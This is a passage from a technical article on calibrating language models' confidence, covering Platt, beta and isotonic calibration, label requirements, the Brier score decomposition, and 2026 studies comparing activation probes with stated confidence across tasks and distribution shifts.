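With a = 0.5 and b = −0.4, the score of 2.0 becomes 0.5 × 2.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is 0.65. The raw output of 0.88 was well above the stated confidence of 0.70, while the calibrated 0.65 is slightly below it. Calibration also moves the score that corresponds to a probability of 0.50 from 0 to 0.8.

Platt scaling is exact if the scores of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Suppose right answers have an average score of 1.8 and wrong ones an average of −0.2, both with a standard deviation of 2, and half of all answers are right. The log-odds of a right answer at score s are then 0.5s − 0.4, which is the map above. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of right ones, the log-odds follow a curve, and no choice of a and b fits it everywhere. The constant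 b includes the log-odds of the base rate, so it becomes wrong when the base rate changes.

A common mistake is to apply the formula to σ(s) instead of s. *Classifier Calibration* shows that Platt scaling hardly helps an overconfident classifier whose outputs already lie between 0 and 1, because a sigmoid of a bounded number has the wrong shape. Converting the outputs back to log-odds first avoids the problem.

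Beta calibration has three parameters and starts from the raw output p = σ(s):

new p = σ(a·ln p − b·ln(1 − p) + c)

When a = b, the first two terms reduce to a·s, which gives Platt scaling, and setting c = 0 as well gives temperature scaling. When a and b differ, the map can stretch low and high outputs by different amounts. With a = b = 0.5 and c = −0.4, scores of 2.0 and −2.0 become 0.65 and 0.20, as under Platt scaling. Raising a to 1 lowers the first only slightly, to 0.63, but lowers the second to 0.08. This would suit a probe that is overconfident when it marks answers as right but reliable when it marks them as wrong.

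The method assumes that the raw outputs of right and wrong answers each follow a beta distribution, a flexible family for numbers between 0 and 1. Its main limit, according to *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), is that the map, plotted as log-odds against log-odds, is roughly two straight lines that meet at a raw output of 0.5 whatever the data. A probe whose errors follow a different pattern above 0.9 than below it needs a more flexible map. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) restricts a and b to positive values, so a higher raw output always gets a higher probability.

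### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning assumes almost nothing about the shape of the map from raw output to probability. It sorts the calibration answers into bins by raw output and assigns each bin the share of its answers that are right. If the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 40 answers and 26 are right, every new answer in that bin gets a probability of 0.65, including the one with the score of 2.0.

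The standard error of that 0.65 is about 0.08, so we can't tell from this bin whether the true figure is 0.60 or 0.70. Wider bins hold more answers but assign the same probability to answers that may differ a lot. If the bins have equal width, most of an overconfident probe's answers also fall in the top bin, leaving others almost empty. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this. Binning doesn't require the probability to rise with the score, so when bins hold few answers, the estimated probabilities can go up and down at random.

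Isotonic regression removes the ups and downs by assuming that the true chance never falls as the score rises. Its usual algorithm, pooling adjacent violators, starts with the labels in order of score. Whenever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it goes on merging neighbouring groups until no value is followed by a lower one. Take five answers with these labels, from the lowest score to the highest:

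| Step | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After pooling the 2nd and 3rd | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the second and third labels are out of order. The algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.5, and stops because 0.5 lies between the 0 before it and the 1 after it. The resulting map has the lowest Brier score on the calibration answers of any map that never decreases. Isotonic regression is in effect histogram binning with bin edges chosen from the data.

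The example also shows that isotonic regression can produce extreme probabilities from very few labels. The lowest answer gets a probability of 0 based on one label, and the top two get 1 based on two. If a later answer with a probability of 1 is wrong, the log loss is infinite. *Classifier Calibration* describes the common workaround of clipping the outputs slightly away from 0 and 1. That prevents the infinite loss, but 0.999 is hardly a better estimate than 1 when it rests on two answers. Isotonic regression would also produce the earlier rule for the ten invented answers, which turned every output above 0.90 into 1 and the rest into 0, and that rule shouldn't be trusted on new answers.

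### How many labels each map needs

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, worked out how many labels are needed to reduce the calibration error to ε. A map with a few parameters needs a number proportional to 1/ε², provided that some setting of its parameters fits well. Histogram binning with B bins needs a number proportional to B/ε². Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels with either method, and binning with ten bins takes about ten times as many labels as fitting the map.

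These results leave out the constants. Standard large-sample statistics gives a rough version with numbers:

typical error ≈ √(k × 0.2 / n)

Here n is the number of labels, k is the number of parameters fitted in the map, and 0.2 is a typical value of p(1 − p). The table uses this rule.

| Map | Numbers to estimate | Labels for an error of 0.05 | Labels for an error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 80 | 500 |
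| Platt scaling | 2 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | 240 | 1,500 |
| Histogram binning, ten bins | 10 | 800 | 5,000 |
| Isotonic regression | depends on the number of steps | several hundred or more | several thousand or more |

The table covers only sampling error, assuming independent labels and a map of the right shape. A temperature fitted on 500 labels can still be far off if the scores also need a shift. In the running example, a Platt map fitted on 160 labels gives 0.65, plus or minus about 0.05, which is consistent with a stated 70 percent. With 1,000 labels the error falls to about 0.02, and sampling error becomes a less likely explanation for the five-point gap.

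Results from small calibration sets roughly agree. Mishra and colleagues trained penalised logistic probes on 400 medical questions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and fitted the calibration maps on 100 further statements. Averaged over the models and four writing styles, the ECE was 0.341 for the raw probe outputs, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression. They attribute isotonic regression's weaker result to overfitting, which is plausible with 100 labels.

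They also report that ECE stayed above 0.05, a common threshold for good calibration, in all but one of the 16 combinations after Platt scaling. But with only 100 test statements in ten bins, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would show an ECE of about 0.08 to 0.10 by chance, so much of the remaining 0.135 could be measurement noise.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, calibrated a different kind of score, based on the probabilities that models give to their tokens when they solve mathematics problems. As few as 50 labels reduced the ECE substantially. The reduction was quicker and steadier on GSMHard, the hardest of their three datasets, which they attribute to the number of mistakes in the sample. A map fitted to a sample with almost no wrong answers can't capture how often high scores are wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gets 35 percent of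 GSMHard right, so 50 labels include about 32 wrong answers, compared with about nine on the easier GSM8K.

One of their fits shows how badly this can turn out. Qwen3 4B answered 94 percent of the problems in a third dataset, SVAMP, correctly. They asked the model whether its answer was true and applied Platt scaling to the probability it gave to "True". The fitted value of a was −0.30, so the map gives lower probabilities to answers with higher scores. Its ECE was still only 0.032, because nearly every answer was right and the map gave nearly every answer a high probability. Checking the sign of a before using a Platt map would reveal this problem.

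### Checking the calibrated probabilities

Testing the resulting probabilities requires labels that neither the probe nor the map has used. Kumar and colleagues found that the usual test, which compares average probability with accuracy in each bin, underestimates the error of maps with continuous outputs, such as Platt scaling. The map may be too high for some answers in a bin and too low for others, and these errors cancel in the average. On an image-recognition model, the measured error after Platt scaling was about 0.02 with 15 bins but at least twice as large with more bins.

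Their solution combines a curve with bins. It fits a curve, such as Platt scaling, sorts the curve's outputs into B bins with equal numbers of answers, and replaces each output with the average output in its bin. The final probability can take only B values, so one can check each value against the outcomes. The method also needs far fewer labels than histogram binning, roughly B + 1/ε² instead of B/ε². Histogram binning averages labels that are all 0 or 1, while this method averages the curve's outputs, which vary less within a bin and may, for example, all lie between 0.63 and 0.68. With 1,000 calibration images and 100 bins per class, its calibration error was 35 percent lower than that of histogram binning.

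Small samples cause the opposite problem, since chance alone creates gaps between probabilities and frequencies. Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology that subtracts the gap one would expect from chance. For a bin with m answers, an average probability of p and a share y that are right, the corrected squared gap is

(p − y)² − y(1 − y)/(m − 1)

Suppose a calibrated probe gives 0.70 to 20 answers and 12 of them are right. The squared gap between 0.70 and the observed accuracy of 0.60 is 0.010. Subtracting the correction, 0.24/19 or about 0.013, leaves a value slightly below zero, so a shortfall of ten points on 20 answers is no evidence that the 0.70 is wrong.

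### A calibration map cannot rescue a poor ranking

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive a, and beta calibration with a positive a and b keep the answers in the same order, so they don't change the AUROC. Isotonic regression can turn a misordered pair into a tie. In the five-label example, it raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 by giving the second and third answers the same probability, 0.5. That gain is measured on the answers used to fit the map, and it doesn't mean the map adds information about them. Histogram binning can reorder whole bins, but like every map of a single score, it can't separate two answers with the same score.

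On JudgeBench, the probe for Llama 70B had an AUROC of 0.58, barely above chance, despite a respectable ECE of 0.077. The probe's AUROC was 0.52 for Llama 8B and 0.71 for Qwen 32B. Stated confidence had similar AUROCs for the two larger judges, 0.58 for Llama 70B and 0.69 for Qwen 32B, so the probe's advantage for them was almost entirely in calibration.

If 64 percent of verdicts are right and the probe's scores follow the normal distributions that Platt scaling assumes, a perfectly calibrated probe with an AUROC of 0.58 would give probabilities between 0.50 and 0.76 about 95 percent of the time. It would almost never return 0.9 or 0.2, even for verdicts that were clearly right or clearly wrong. A probability of 0.65 from this probe is close to the base rate, so it gives little reason to doubt a judge that states 90 percent confidence in a particular verdict.

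## How calibrated probes and stated confidence compare in tests

Three studies from 2026 compare probes with stated confidence on the same answers. They cover ten models in total, and the tasks are forecasting news events, answering factual questions and solving mathematics problems. The probes usually have the lower ECE. Activations may carry more information than the stated number, or the probes may do better only because they were trained on thousands of labels, while the stated confidence was not fitted to any. All ten models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the gaps may differ in size for those stronger models.

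### Forecasts of news events

Eternis-Forecaster 8B answers questions such as which court will hold a certain hearing, usually with five news articles in its prompt. Sarfati and colleagues at Eternis and the interpretability company Goodfire collected one forecast for each of about 50,000 questions with known outcomes. A second language model graded each forecast as right or wrong, and those grades became the training labels.

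The researchers tried three ways of reducing the activations of a whole text to one score. A mean-pooling probe averages the activations over all tokens. An attention probe takes a weighted average with learned weights. A covariance probe compresses each activation into two lists of 64 numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages the products over the tokens. Its score can therefore depend on which features tend to occur together. Combining the three types with 36 layers and seven stopping points in the text gave 756 probes. The researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that reads until late in the model's reasoning.

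On 3,020 test forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions, this probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. The two ranked the forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence. The stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70 percent of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true only 44 percent of the time. Attention probes also ranked the forecasts well, though they were overconfident.

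The probe's ECE may be as low as this test can measure. The ten forecasts on each question are partly redundant, and with 302 questions even a perfectly calibrated source could show an ECE of up to about 0.05 by chance. The researchers also appear to have picked the best of the 756 probes using the same test questions, which would make its results look better than they are. This effect is probably small, because performance changed smoothly from layer to layer.

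The equal AUROCs matter more because they mean that the probe's advantage on these forecasts was in its scale, and a calibration map can correct the scale of stated confidence. A map that turned a stated 0.93 into 0.70 and a stated 0.75 into 0.44 would remove much of the error in stated confidence, and fitting it would take far fewer labels than the probe used.

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. They trained the probes on 11,835 forecasts, and this time used separate validation questions to choose the layer and probe design. The table gives the results on 2,960 test forecasts, using the probes' raw outputs.

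| Model | ECE: probe | ECE: stated | AUROC: probe | AUROC: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The probes also rank better here, but part of that advantage could come from leaks. The probes use only activations from before the final answer, but by then GLM-4.7-Flash had often drafted an answer in its reasoning, and GLM-4.5-Air had sometimes written down a probability. A probe that detects a probability already written down is hardly an independent check on the stated one. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without the affected forecasts. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 forecasts remained, and the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.110 (95 percent interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 remained, and the probe's lead was 0.055, with an interval that includes zero (−0.006 to 0.111).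 The probes were better calibrated than the stated probabilities for all three models, but clearly better at ranking for only one.

### Factual questions

The gaps were much larger on factual questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, which reason in writing before they answer. They took 1,000 questions from each of four collections and sampled ten answers to each question. The models wrote a confidence from 1 to 100 after every answer.

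The researchers trained a linear probe on about 10,000 graded answers to TriviaQA questions. Its input was a single activation, taken at the last token before the answer. They also chose the probe's layer and penalty using only TriviaQA, so it was not trained or tuned on the other three collections. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Share right | ECE: stated | ECE: probe | AUROC: stated | AUROC: probe |
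|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |

The probe did better in every row, and the same was true for Ministral. Across both models, its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. The 38-fold ratio comes from EntityQuestions, where the probe's ECE was 0.014 ± 0.009. That ratio is unstable because its denominator is so small and uncertain, so the difference of about 0.5 is more reliable.

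Two possible flaws in the comparison had little effect on the results. Qwen gave a usable confidence for only 72 percent of its NQ-open answers, but the probe-based methods kept their lead when Xi and colleagues compared methods only on questions where each had enough usable scores. They also sampled 500 graded TriviaQA answers and reviewed by hand every one that didn't exactly match the reference. They changed two grades, which left the ECEs the same.

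*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also found that probes did better than stated confidence, but by a smaller margin. On factual recall and logical reasoning, the best linear probes had little more than half the ECE of stated confidence, and their AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 higher.

### Ranking questions and ranking answers

The probe's AUROC of 0.948 mostly reflects how well it distinguishes questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Qwen's 10,000 TriviaQA answers form almost 20 million pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Only 266 questions received both kinds of answer, and ten answers to one question make at most 25 such pairs, so fewer than 7,000 pairs compare two answers to the same question. A score that gave the same number to every answer to a question could therefore still have a very high AUROC.

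Xi and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC within questions, using only questions that had both right and wrong answers. The table pools all four collections. "Answer frequency" is the share of the ten samples that gave the same answer as the one being scored.

| Model | Probe | Answer frequency | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.544 |

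The probe does better at this than chance or the model's stated confidence, but no better than counting how often an answer comes up. It is also a poor way to choose between answers. When Qwen answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, the answer with the highest probe score was right for 77.8 percent of questions, and the most common answer was right for 77.1 percent. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9 percent, so a better selection method could have done much better than both.

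The probe also misses mistakes that the model makes every time. In a separate experiment, Xi and colleagues gave Qwen multiple-choice questions, each with the options in four different orders. When Qwen picked the same wrong option in all four, a probe trained on multiple-choice questions still gave an average probability of 0.67 that the answer was correct.

If a model states 70 percent confidence in an answer and a calibrated probe gives 40 percent, the lower score is a reason for doubt, mainly because the model tends to fail on questions like this one. If the model gives a different answer on a second try, the two probe scores will be only weak evidence about which answer is right. If the model has a firm misconception, the probe may well give a score near 70 percent and appear to confirm the stated confidence.

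### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with ranking, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them.

Start with one bin of answers that all have the same probability p, and let y be the share of them that are right. Right answers contribute (1 − p)² each and wrong ones p², so the average is

y(1 − p)² + (1 − y)p² = (p − y)² + y(1 − y)

The term (p − y)² is the bin's calibration error, and y(1 − y) is the error that would remain if p equaled y. This remaining error is small when nearly all or nearly none of the bin's answers are right, and largest when half of them are.

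Now average over all the bins, in proportion to the number of answers in each. Let ȳ be the base rate. The average of y over the bins is ȳ, and the average of y² is ȳ² plus the variance of y between bins. The average of y(1 − y) is therefore ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus that variance. This gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = sum over bins of (n/N) × (p − y)²
- resolution = sum over bins of (n/N) × (y − ȳ)²
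- uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

A lower reliability term is better, despite its name. Resolution is higher when the bins differ more in accuracy, which means the number separates answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and the model's answers, so it is the same for any two sources tested on the same answers.

In the earlier table of ten invented answers, seven were right, so the uncertainty term is 0.21. The stated confidence was always 0.70. Its reliability term is 0 because it matched the overall accuracy, and its resolution is 0 because it never varied, so its Brier score is 0.21. The probe's two bins had accuracies of 1 and 0. Its resolution is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the highest possible, but its reliability term is 0.225. The three terms give a Brier score of 0.225, slightly below the exact score of 0.226 because the probabilities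 within each bin were not quite equal.

A calibration map can bring the reliability term close to zero, but it can't add resolution. Resolution is therefore the fairer basis for comparing a source adjusted by a calibration map with an unadjusted one.

On SimpleQA-Verified, Xi and colleagues' hardest questions, Qwen's probe had a Brier score of 0.076, made up of a reliability term of 0.019, minus a resolution of 0.004, plus an uncertainty of 0.061. A constant forecast of 6.6 percent, the base rate, would have scored about 0.06, which is better than the probe, even though the probe's ECE was almost nine times lower than that of the stated confidence. On TriviaQA, by contrast, the probe's resolution was 0.116, more than half of the uncertainty of 0.197, while the stated confidence had a resolution of 0.059.

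### Low ECE with little information

Ghosh and colleagues designed their audit of five Qwen2.5 models around this distinction. They pre-registered it, fixing their hypotheses and the criteria for passing them before collecting results. Each model answered six sets of 500 questions, three of factual recall and three of mathematics. The models stated their confidence with one of five labels, from "NO_IDEA" to "CERTAIN", and the researchers converted each label to a fixed probability.

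Unlike the probes above, theirs reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and its training labels record whether the model's ten sampled answers had high or low semantic entropy. It therefore learned to predict disagreement between answers, not correctness. The researchers calibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question set.

The table compares three signals on the 842 questions that had all of them. The base rate was 28 percent, so the uncertainty is 0.202.

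| Signal | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Self-consistency | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has a better ECE than self-consistency but a worse Brier score, because its resolution is lower. Stated confidence removes about a sixth of the uncertainty, the probe a quarter and self-consistency nearly a third, although self-consistency takes about ten times as much compute. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.50.

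The difference in ECE between the probe and the stated confidence is also too small to be meaningful. With 842 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated source would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance alone. That figure is lower for a source whose values fall in only a few bins, because each bin holds more answers and its accuracy varies less by chance. The pre-registered test, which used a larger and less evenly matched set of questions, also found no significant difference between the highest and lowest ECE. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that self-consistency would have the lowest ECE, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. The results were 0.043 for self-consistency, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence.

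Resolution can also come from differences in difficulty between question sets. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of one question set right and 60 percent of another set of the same size. Giving every answer in the first set 0.10 and every answer in the second 0.60 is perfectly calibrated and has a resolution of 0.0625, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either set. Calibrating each combination separately adds this kind of information. The rank correlation between the stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after calibration, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between the sets. Part of the stated confidence's resolution of 0.032 therefore probably comes from the calibration map and not from anything the model wrote. The same applies to the probe's 0.052, so the gap between them is more informative than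 either figure.

ECE can also improve for reasons that have little to do with calibration. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested models in conversations where a user tries to change the model's mind. The ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38 after the user's attempt, yet average confidence was about 0.3 below accuracy both before and after. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73, while the probe's fell from 0.85 to 0.65, so the probe's lead in ranking can reverse within a single conversation.

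### Giving both numbers the same labels

Xi and colleagues trained their probe on about 10,000 graded answers but took the stated confidence directly from the model. Comparing the two ECEs is therefore somewhat unfair to the stated confidence, which was not calibrated on any labels. They also ran a fairer test, in which they used isotonic regression to fit a calibration map for the stated confidence on the same labels.

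To check whether the probe does better only because it has more inputs, the researchers also fitted a logistic model to features of the text: the stated confidence, the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitant phrases and the token probabilities. They did all the fitting on TriviaQA, and the last column averages the other three datasets.

| Model and number | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Brier score, TriviaQA | ECE, other three |
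|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: stated | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 | 0.542 |
| Qwen: stated, with map | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 | 0.274 |
| Qwen: text features | 0.042 | 0.858 | 0.128 | 0.332 |
| Qwen: probe | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.080 | 0.062 |
| Ministral: stated | 0.247 | 0.669 | 0.263 | 0.634 |
| Ministral: stated, with map | 0.020 | 0.669 | 0.188 | 0.316 |
| Ministral: text features | 0.042 | 0.770 | 0.174 | 0.329 |
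| Ministral: probe | 0.019 | 0.915 | 0.106 | 0.100 |

On TriviaQA, the probe's advantage in ECE disappears. The objection is right about ECE, and a claim such as "ten times better calibrated" mostly reflects which method was fitted using labels. The probe still ranks answers better. Since both ECEs are near zero, the gap in Brier score for Qwen (0.080 for the probe, 0.128 for stated confidence) comes almost entirely from resolution, and further calibrating the stated confidence would not close it.

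Qwen's stated confidence is informative, though it varies within a narrow range. On TriviaQA questions where it averaged about 0.87, 42 percent of the answers were right. Where it averaged about 0.94, 89 percent were. A reader would hardly notice the difference between 0.87 and 0.94, but the calibration map can convert those values to 0.42 and 0.89.

The map works less well on the other collections because Qwen still states high confidence on questions it usually gets wrong, and the map converts that confidence into success rates from TriviaQA. The probe's scores fall on harder questions, so its probabilities stay closer to Qwen's actual accuracy. This advantage on factual questions has limits, as the SimpleQA result shows, and it doesn't extend to Qwen's mathematics answers, where the same probe was badly miscalibrated.

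Xi and colleagues also tested ConfTuner, an existing method that uses labels to fine-tune the model so that its stated confidence has a better Brier score, instead of adjusting the number afterward. After training on the same TriviaQA questions, Qwen's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.913 there, not far below the probe's 0.948. On the other three collections, its average AUROC was slightly higher than the probe's (0.815 against 0.795), but its ECE was twice as high (0.125 against 0.062). Much of the probe's lead in ranking therefore seems to arise because the model hadn't been trained to state an informative number, so that lead doesn't show that a stated number can't carry the information.

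A second test with equal labels gave a similar result, with a much smaller gap. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to two probes and four signals from the outputs of Qwen3.5-9B. One of these signals, "direct mean", is apparently the model's average stated confidence. Its ECE fell from 0.221 to 0.020, while the linear probe's fell from 0.141 to 0.072. The linear probe still had the lowest Brier score of all six, at 0.184, compared with 0.198 for direct mean. However, it beat the best alternative, a signal based on the spread of the model's sampled answers, by only 0.003. In mathematics, too, Sarfati and colleagues found a model whose recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe but ranked answers less well.

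Shi and colleagues warn that pooled results can understate the error for someone who uses a model for only one task. For signals from the outputs of other models, calibration on a mixture of tasks lowered the ECE for the whole mixture to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. The pooled error was lower because estimates that were too high on one task cancelled out estimates that were too low on another.

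The choice between the probe and the stated confidence also depends on how many labels are available. A couple of hundred graded answers are enough to fit a reasonable Platt map to the stated confidence, while most of the probes in these comparisons were trained on thousands. Labels for trivia are easy enough to get that the probe's better ranking justifies collecting them. Labels are scarce for an AI that reports experimental effects, and someone with 150 checked claims could probably recalibrate its stated confidence but would probably need many more to train a probe like the ones tested here.

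## What happens when the questions change

A calibration map holds for the mix of questions it was fitted on. If the mix changes, the same probe score can correspond to a different share of right answers, even though the model, probe and map stay the same. The mix often changes in practice because people collect labels for questions whose answers are easy to grade, then want probabilities for questions whose answers are harder to grade.

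### Correcting for a new base rate

The simplest change is in the base rate, the share of answers that are right. Suppose someone calibrates a probe on 1,000 answers, half of them right, and 100 have scores that map to 0.70. Of those 100, 70 are right and 30 are wrong, so 14 percent of all right answers and 6 percent of all wrong answers have these scores. Suppose the probe is then used on 1,000 answers to harder questions, and only 100 are right. If the same percentages hold, 14 right and 54 wrong answers have these scores. The share that are right is 14/68, or 0.21, so an output of 0.70 would be 49 percentage points too high.

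Bayes' rule gives the general form. Write π for the base rate, and f(s | right) and f(s | wrong) for how common the score s is among right and wrong answers. Then

odds of being right at score s = π/(1 − π) × f(s | right)/f(s | wrong)

The second factor is the evidence from the score, and it doesn't contain the base rate. To move to a new set of questions, one divides by the old prior odds and multiplies by the new ones:

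new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)]

In the example, multiplying the odds of 7 to 3 by 1/9 gives odds of 0.26, or a probability of 0.21. The correction subtracts 2.20 from every answer's log-odds, so only the constant b in a Platt map changes. The running example's map, with a = 0.5 and b = −0.4, gave the score of 2.0 a probability of 0.65. If half of the answers used to fit that map were right and only a tenth of the new ones are, b becomes −2.6 and the probability becomes 0.17. The stated confidence of 70 percent is 5 points above the probe's probability before the correction and 53 points above it afterwards.

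The correction assumes that right answers and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores as before. Statisticians call this label shift or prior shift. Under this assumption the AUROC can't change, and one can estimate the new base rate without labels. In the example, 68 of the 1,000 new answers have the given score. Since 14 percent of right answers and 6 percent of wrong answers get that score, only a base rate of 10 percent produces 68. A standard algorithm estimates the base rate from all scores together. It corrects the probabilities using a guess at the base rate, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats.

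Unlabelled scores alone aren't enough to tell when the assumption is false. Suppose the harder questions also produce more convincing mistakes, so that 12 percent of wrong answers have the score instead of 6 percent. Then 122 answers have it and only 14 of them are right, so the correct probability is 0.11. Someone who still assumed the old percentages would infer from the 122 that 78 percent of the new answers are right, and would raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.89. Using the true base rate instead would give 0.21, which is still nearly twice the correct figure.

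### When the scores already follow the difficulty

A probe's scores can also fall on their own when the questions get harder, and correcting for the new base rate then makes the probe's calibration worse. Xi and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, where the model's accuracy was 73 percent. The probe stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions, where accuracy was 27 percent, because its average output fell along with the accuracy. The correction would have multiplied all the odds by 0.135 and turned a well-calibrated 0.70 into 0.24. This result fits a different kind of change, called covariate shift, in which the new set contains more questions that the model can't answer, but answers with a given score are right about as often as before.

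Xi and colleagues also applied the probe to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, without training or recalibrating it on any mathematics. It still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864 compared with 0.638 for the stated confidence, but its ECE was 0.398. Qwen got 94 percent of these answers right, so an ECE that large means the probe's average output was between 0.55 and 0.66. The stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.045, but stating 95 percent for every answer would have given an even lower ECE.

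They attribute the probe's error to the rise in accuracy from 73 to 94 percent. That can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy changed by more than twice as much on EntityQuestions without damaging the probe's estimates. Mathematics differed in that the probe's outputs fell while accuracy rose. A base-rate correction would have helped there, raising an output of 0.60 to 0.90. Someone who knew only the accuracies on the three sets could not have told that the correction helps on mathematics but ruins the estimates on EntityQuestions.

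### Harder problems and other news sources

Sarfati and colleagues ran a mathematics test in which the training and test questions were more alike. They trained probes on 3,999 problems from the MATH collection and tested them on 580 answers to 145 problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. They used two models, the original Qwen3-8B and the same model after further training with DCPO, which rewards correct answers and well-calibrated stated confidence separately. The table compares each probe with the best signal from the model's output.

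| Model | AUROC: probe | AUROC: best output signal | ECE: probe | ECE: best output signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| After DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The 0.270 comes from the original model's token probabilities, since that model wasn't asked for a confidence, and the 0.125 comes from the second model's stated confidence. Both were measured after isotonic regression. On new questions, the probe on the second model has a higher AUROC than the probe on the first but is worse calibrated, so better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration. The second model's stated confidence stayed slightly better calibrated than its probe, perhaps because the model had been trained to state calibrated numbers.

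In forecasting, the same researchers applied their probe to questions based on other news sources. Its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. The AI's stated confidence had a higher ECE on both, at 0.089 and 0.178. Still, someone who expected the probe's error to stay at 0.044 on the Al Jazeera questions would have underestimated it by a factor of about three.

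### Failures at a fixed base rate

Some transfers fail even when the base rate barely changes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tested probes that read the prompt before the model answers, using factual, logical and mathematical questions. With 500 training labels from the same dataset, the average ECE for each of the five models was between 0.19 and 0.26. When the labels came from other datasets in the same domain, it was between 0.29 and 0.34. When they came from a different domain, such as factual questions for a probe tested on mathematics, the average was 0.60. More labels didn't help, as the average stayed between 0.55 and 0.62 at every training size from 25 to 500 labels.

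The paper balances its samples so that neither right nor wrong answers make up more than 65 percent. Assigning 0.50 to every question would therefore give an ECE of at most 0.15, compared with the probes' 0.60. The balancing also rules out a change in base rate as the main cause of the high ECE. The probes must have given many answers extreme probabilities that had little to do with whether they were right.

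Mishra and colleagues tried to separate kinds of change that such tests usually mix. They trained their probes on textbook-style questions with one right and one wrong answer each, so the base rate was one half. On new facts in the same style, the average AUROC across four models was 0.775. The table shows how much the AUROC dropped when one thing changed.

| Change | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
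| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam collection: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam collection: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The specialty figure comes from separate probes, trained on seven specialties and tested on eight others. It is surprisingly small, given how different kidney disease and rheumatology are. On MedMCQA, an Indian entrance exam, AUROCs were only 0.52 to 0.60. The researchers rewrote 100 of its questions in the style of the original exam, and the AUROC barely changed (0.559 against 0.561), so question format didn't explain the low scores. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong options were written, which is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

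The scale of the probe's raw outputs changed even where the probe still ranked answers fairly well. For one model, the raw output cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

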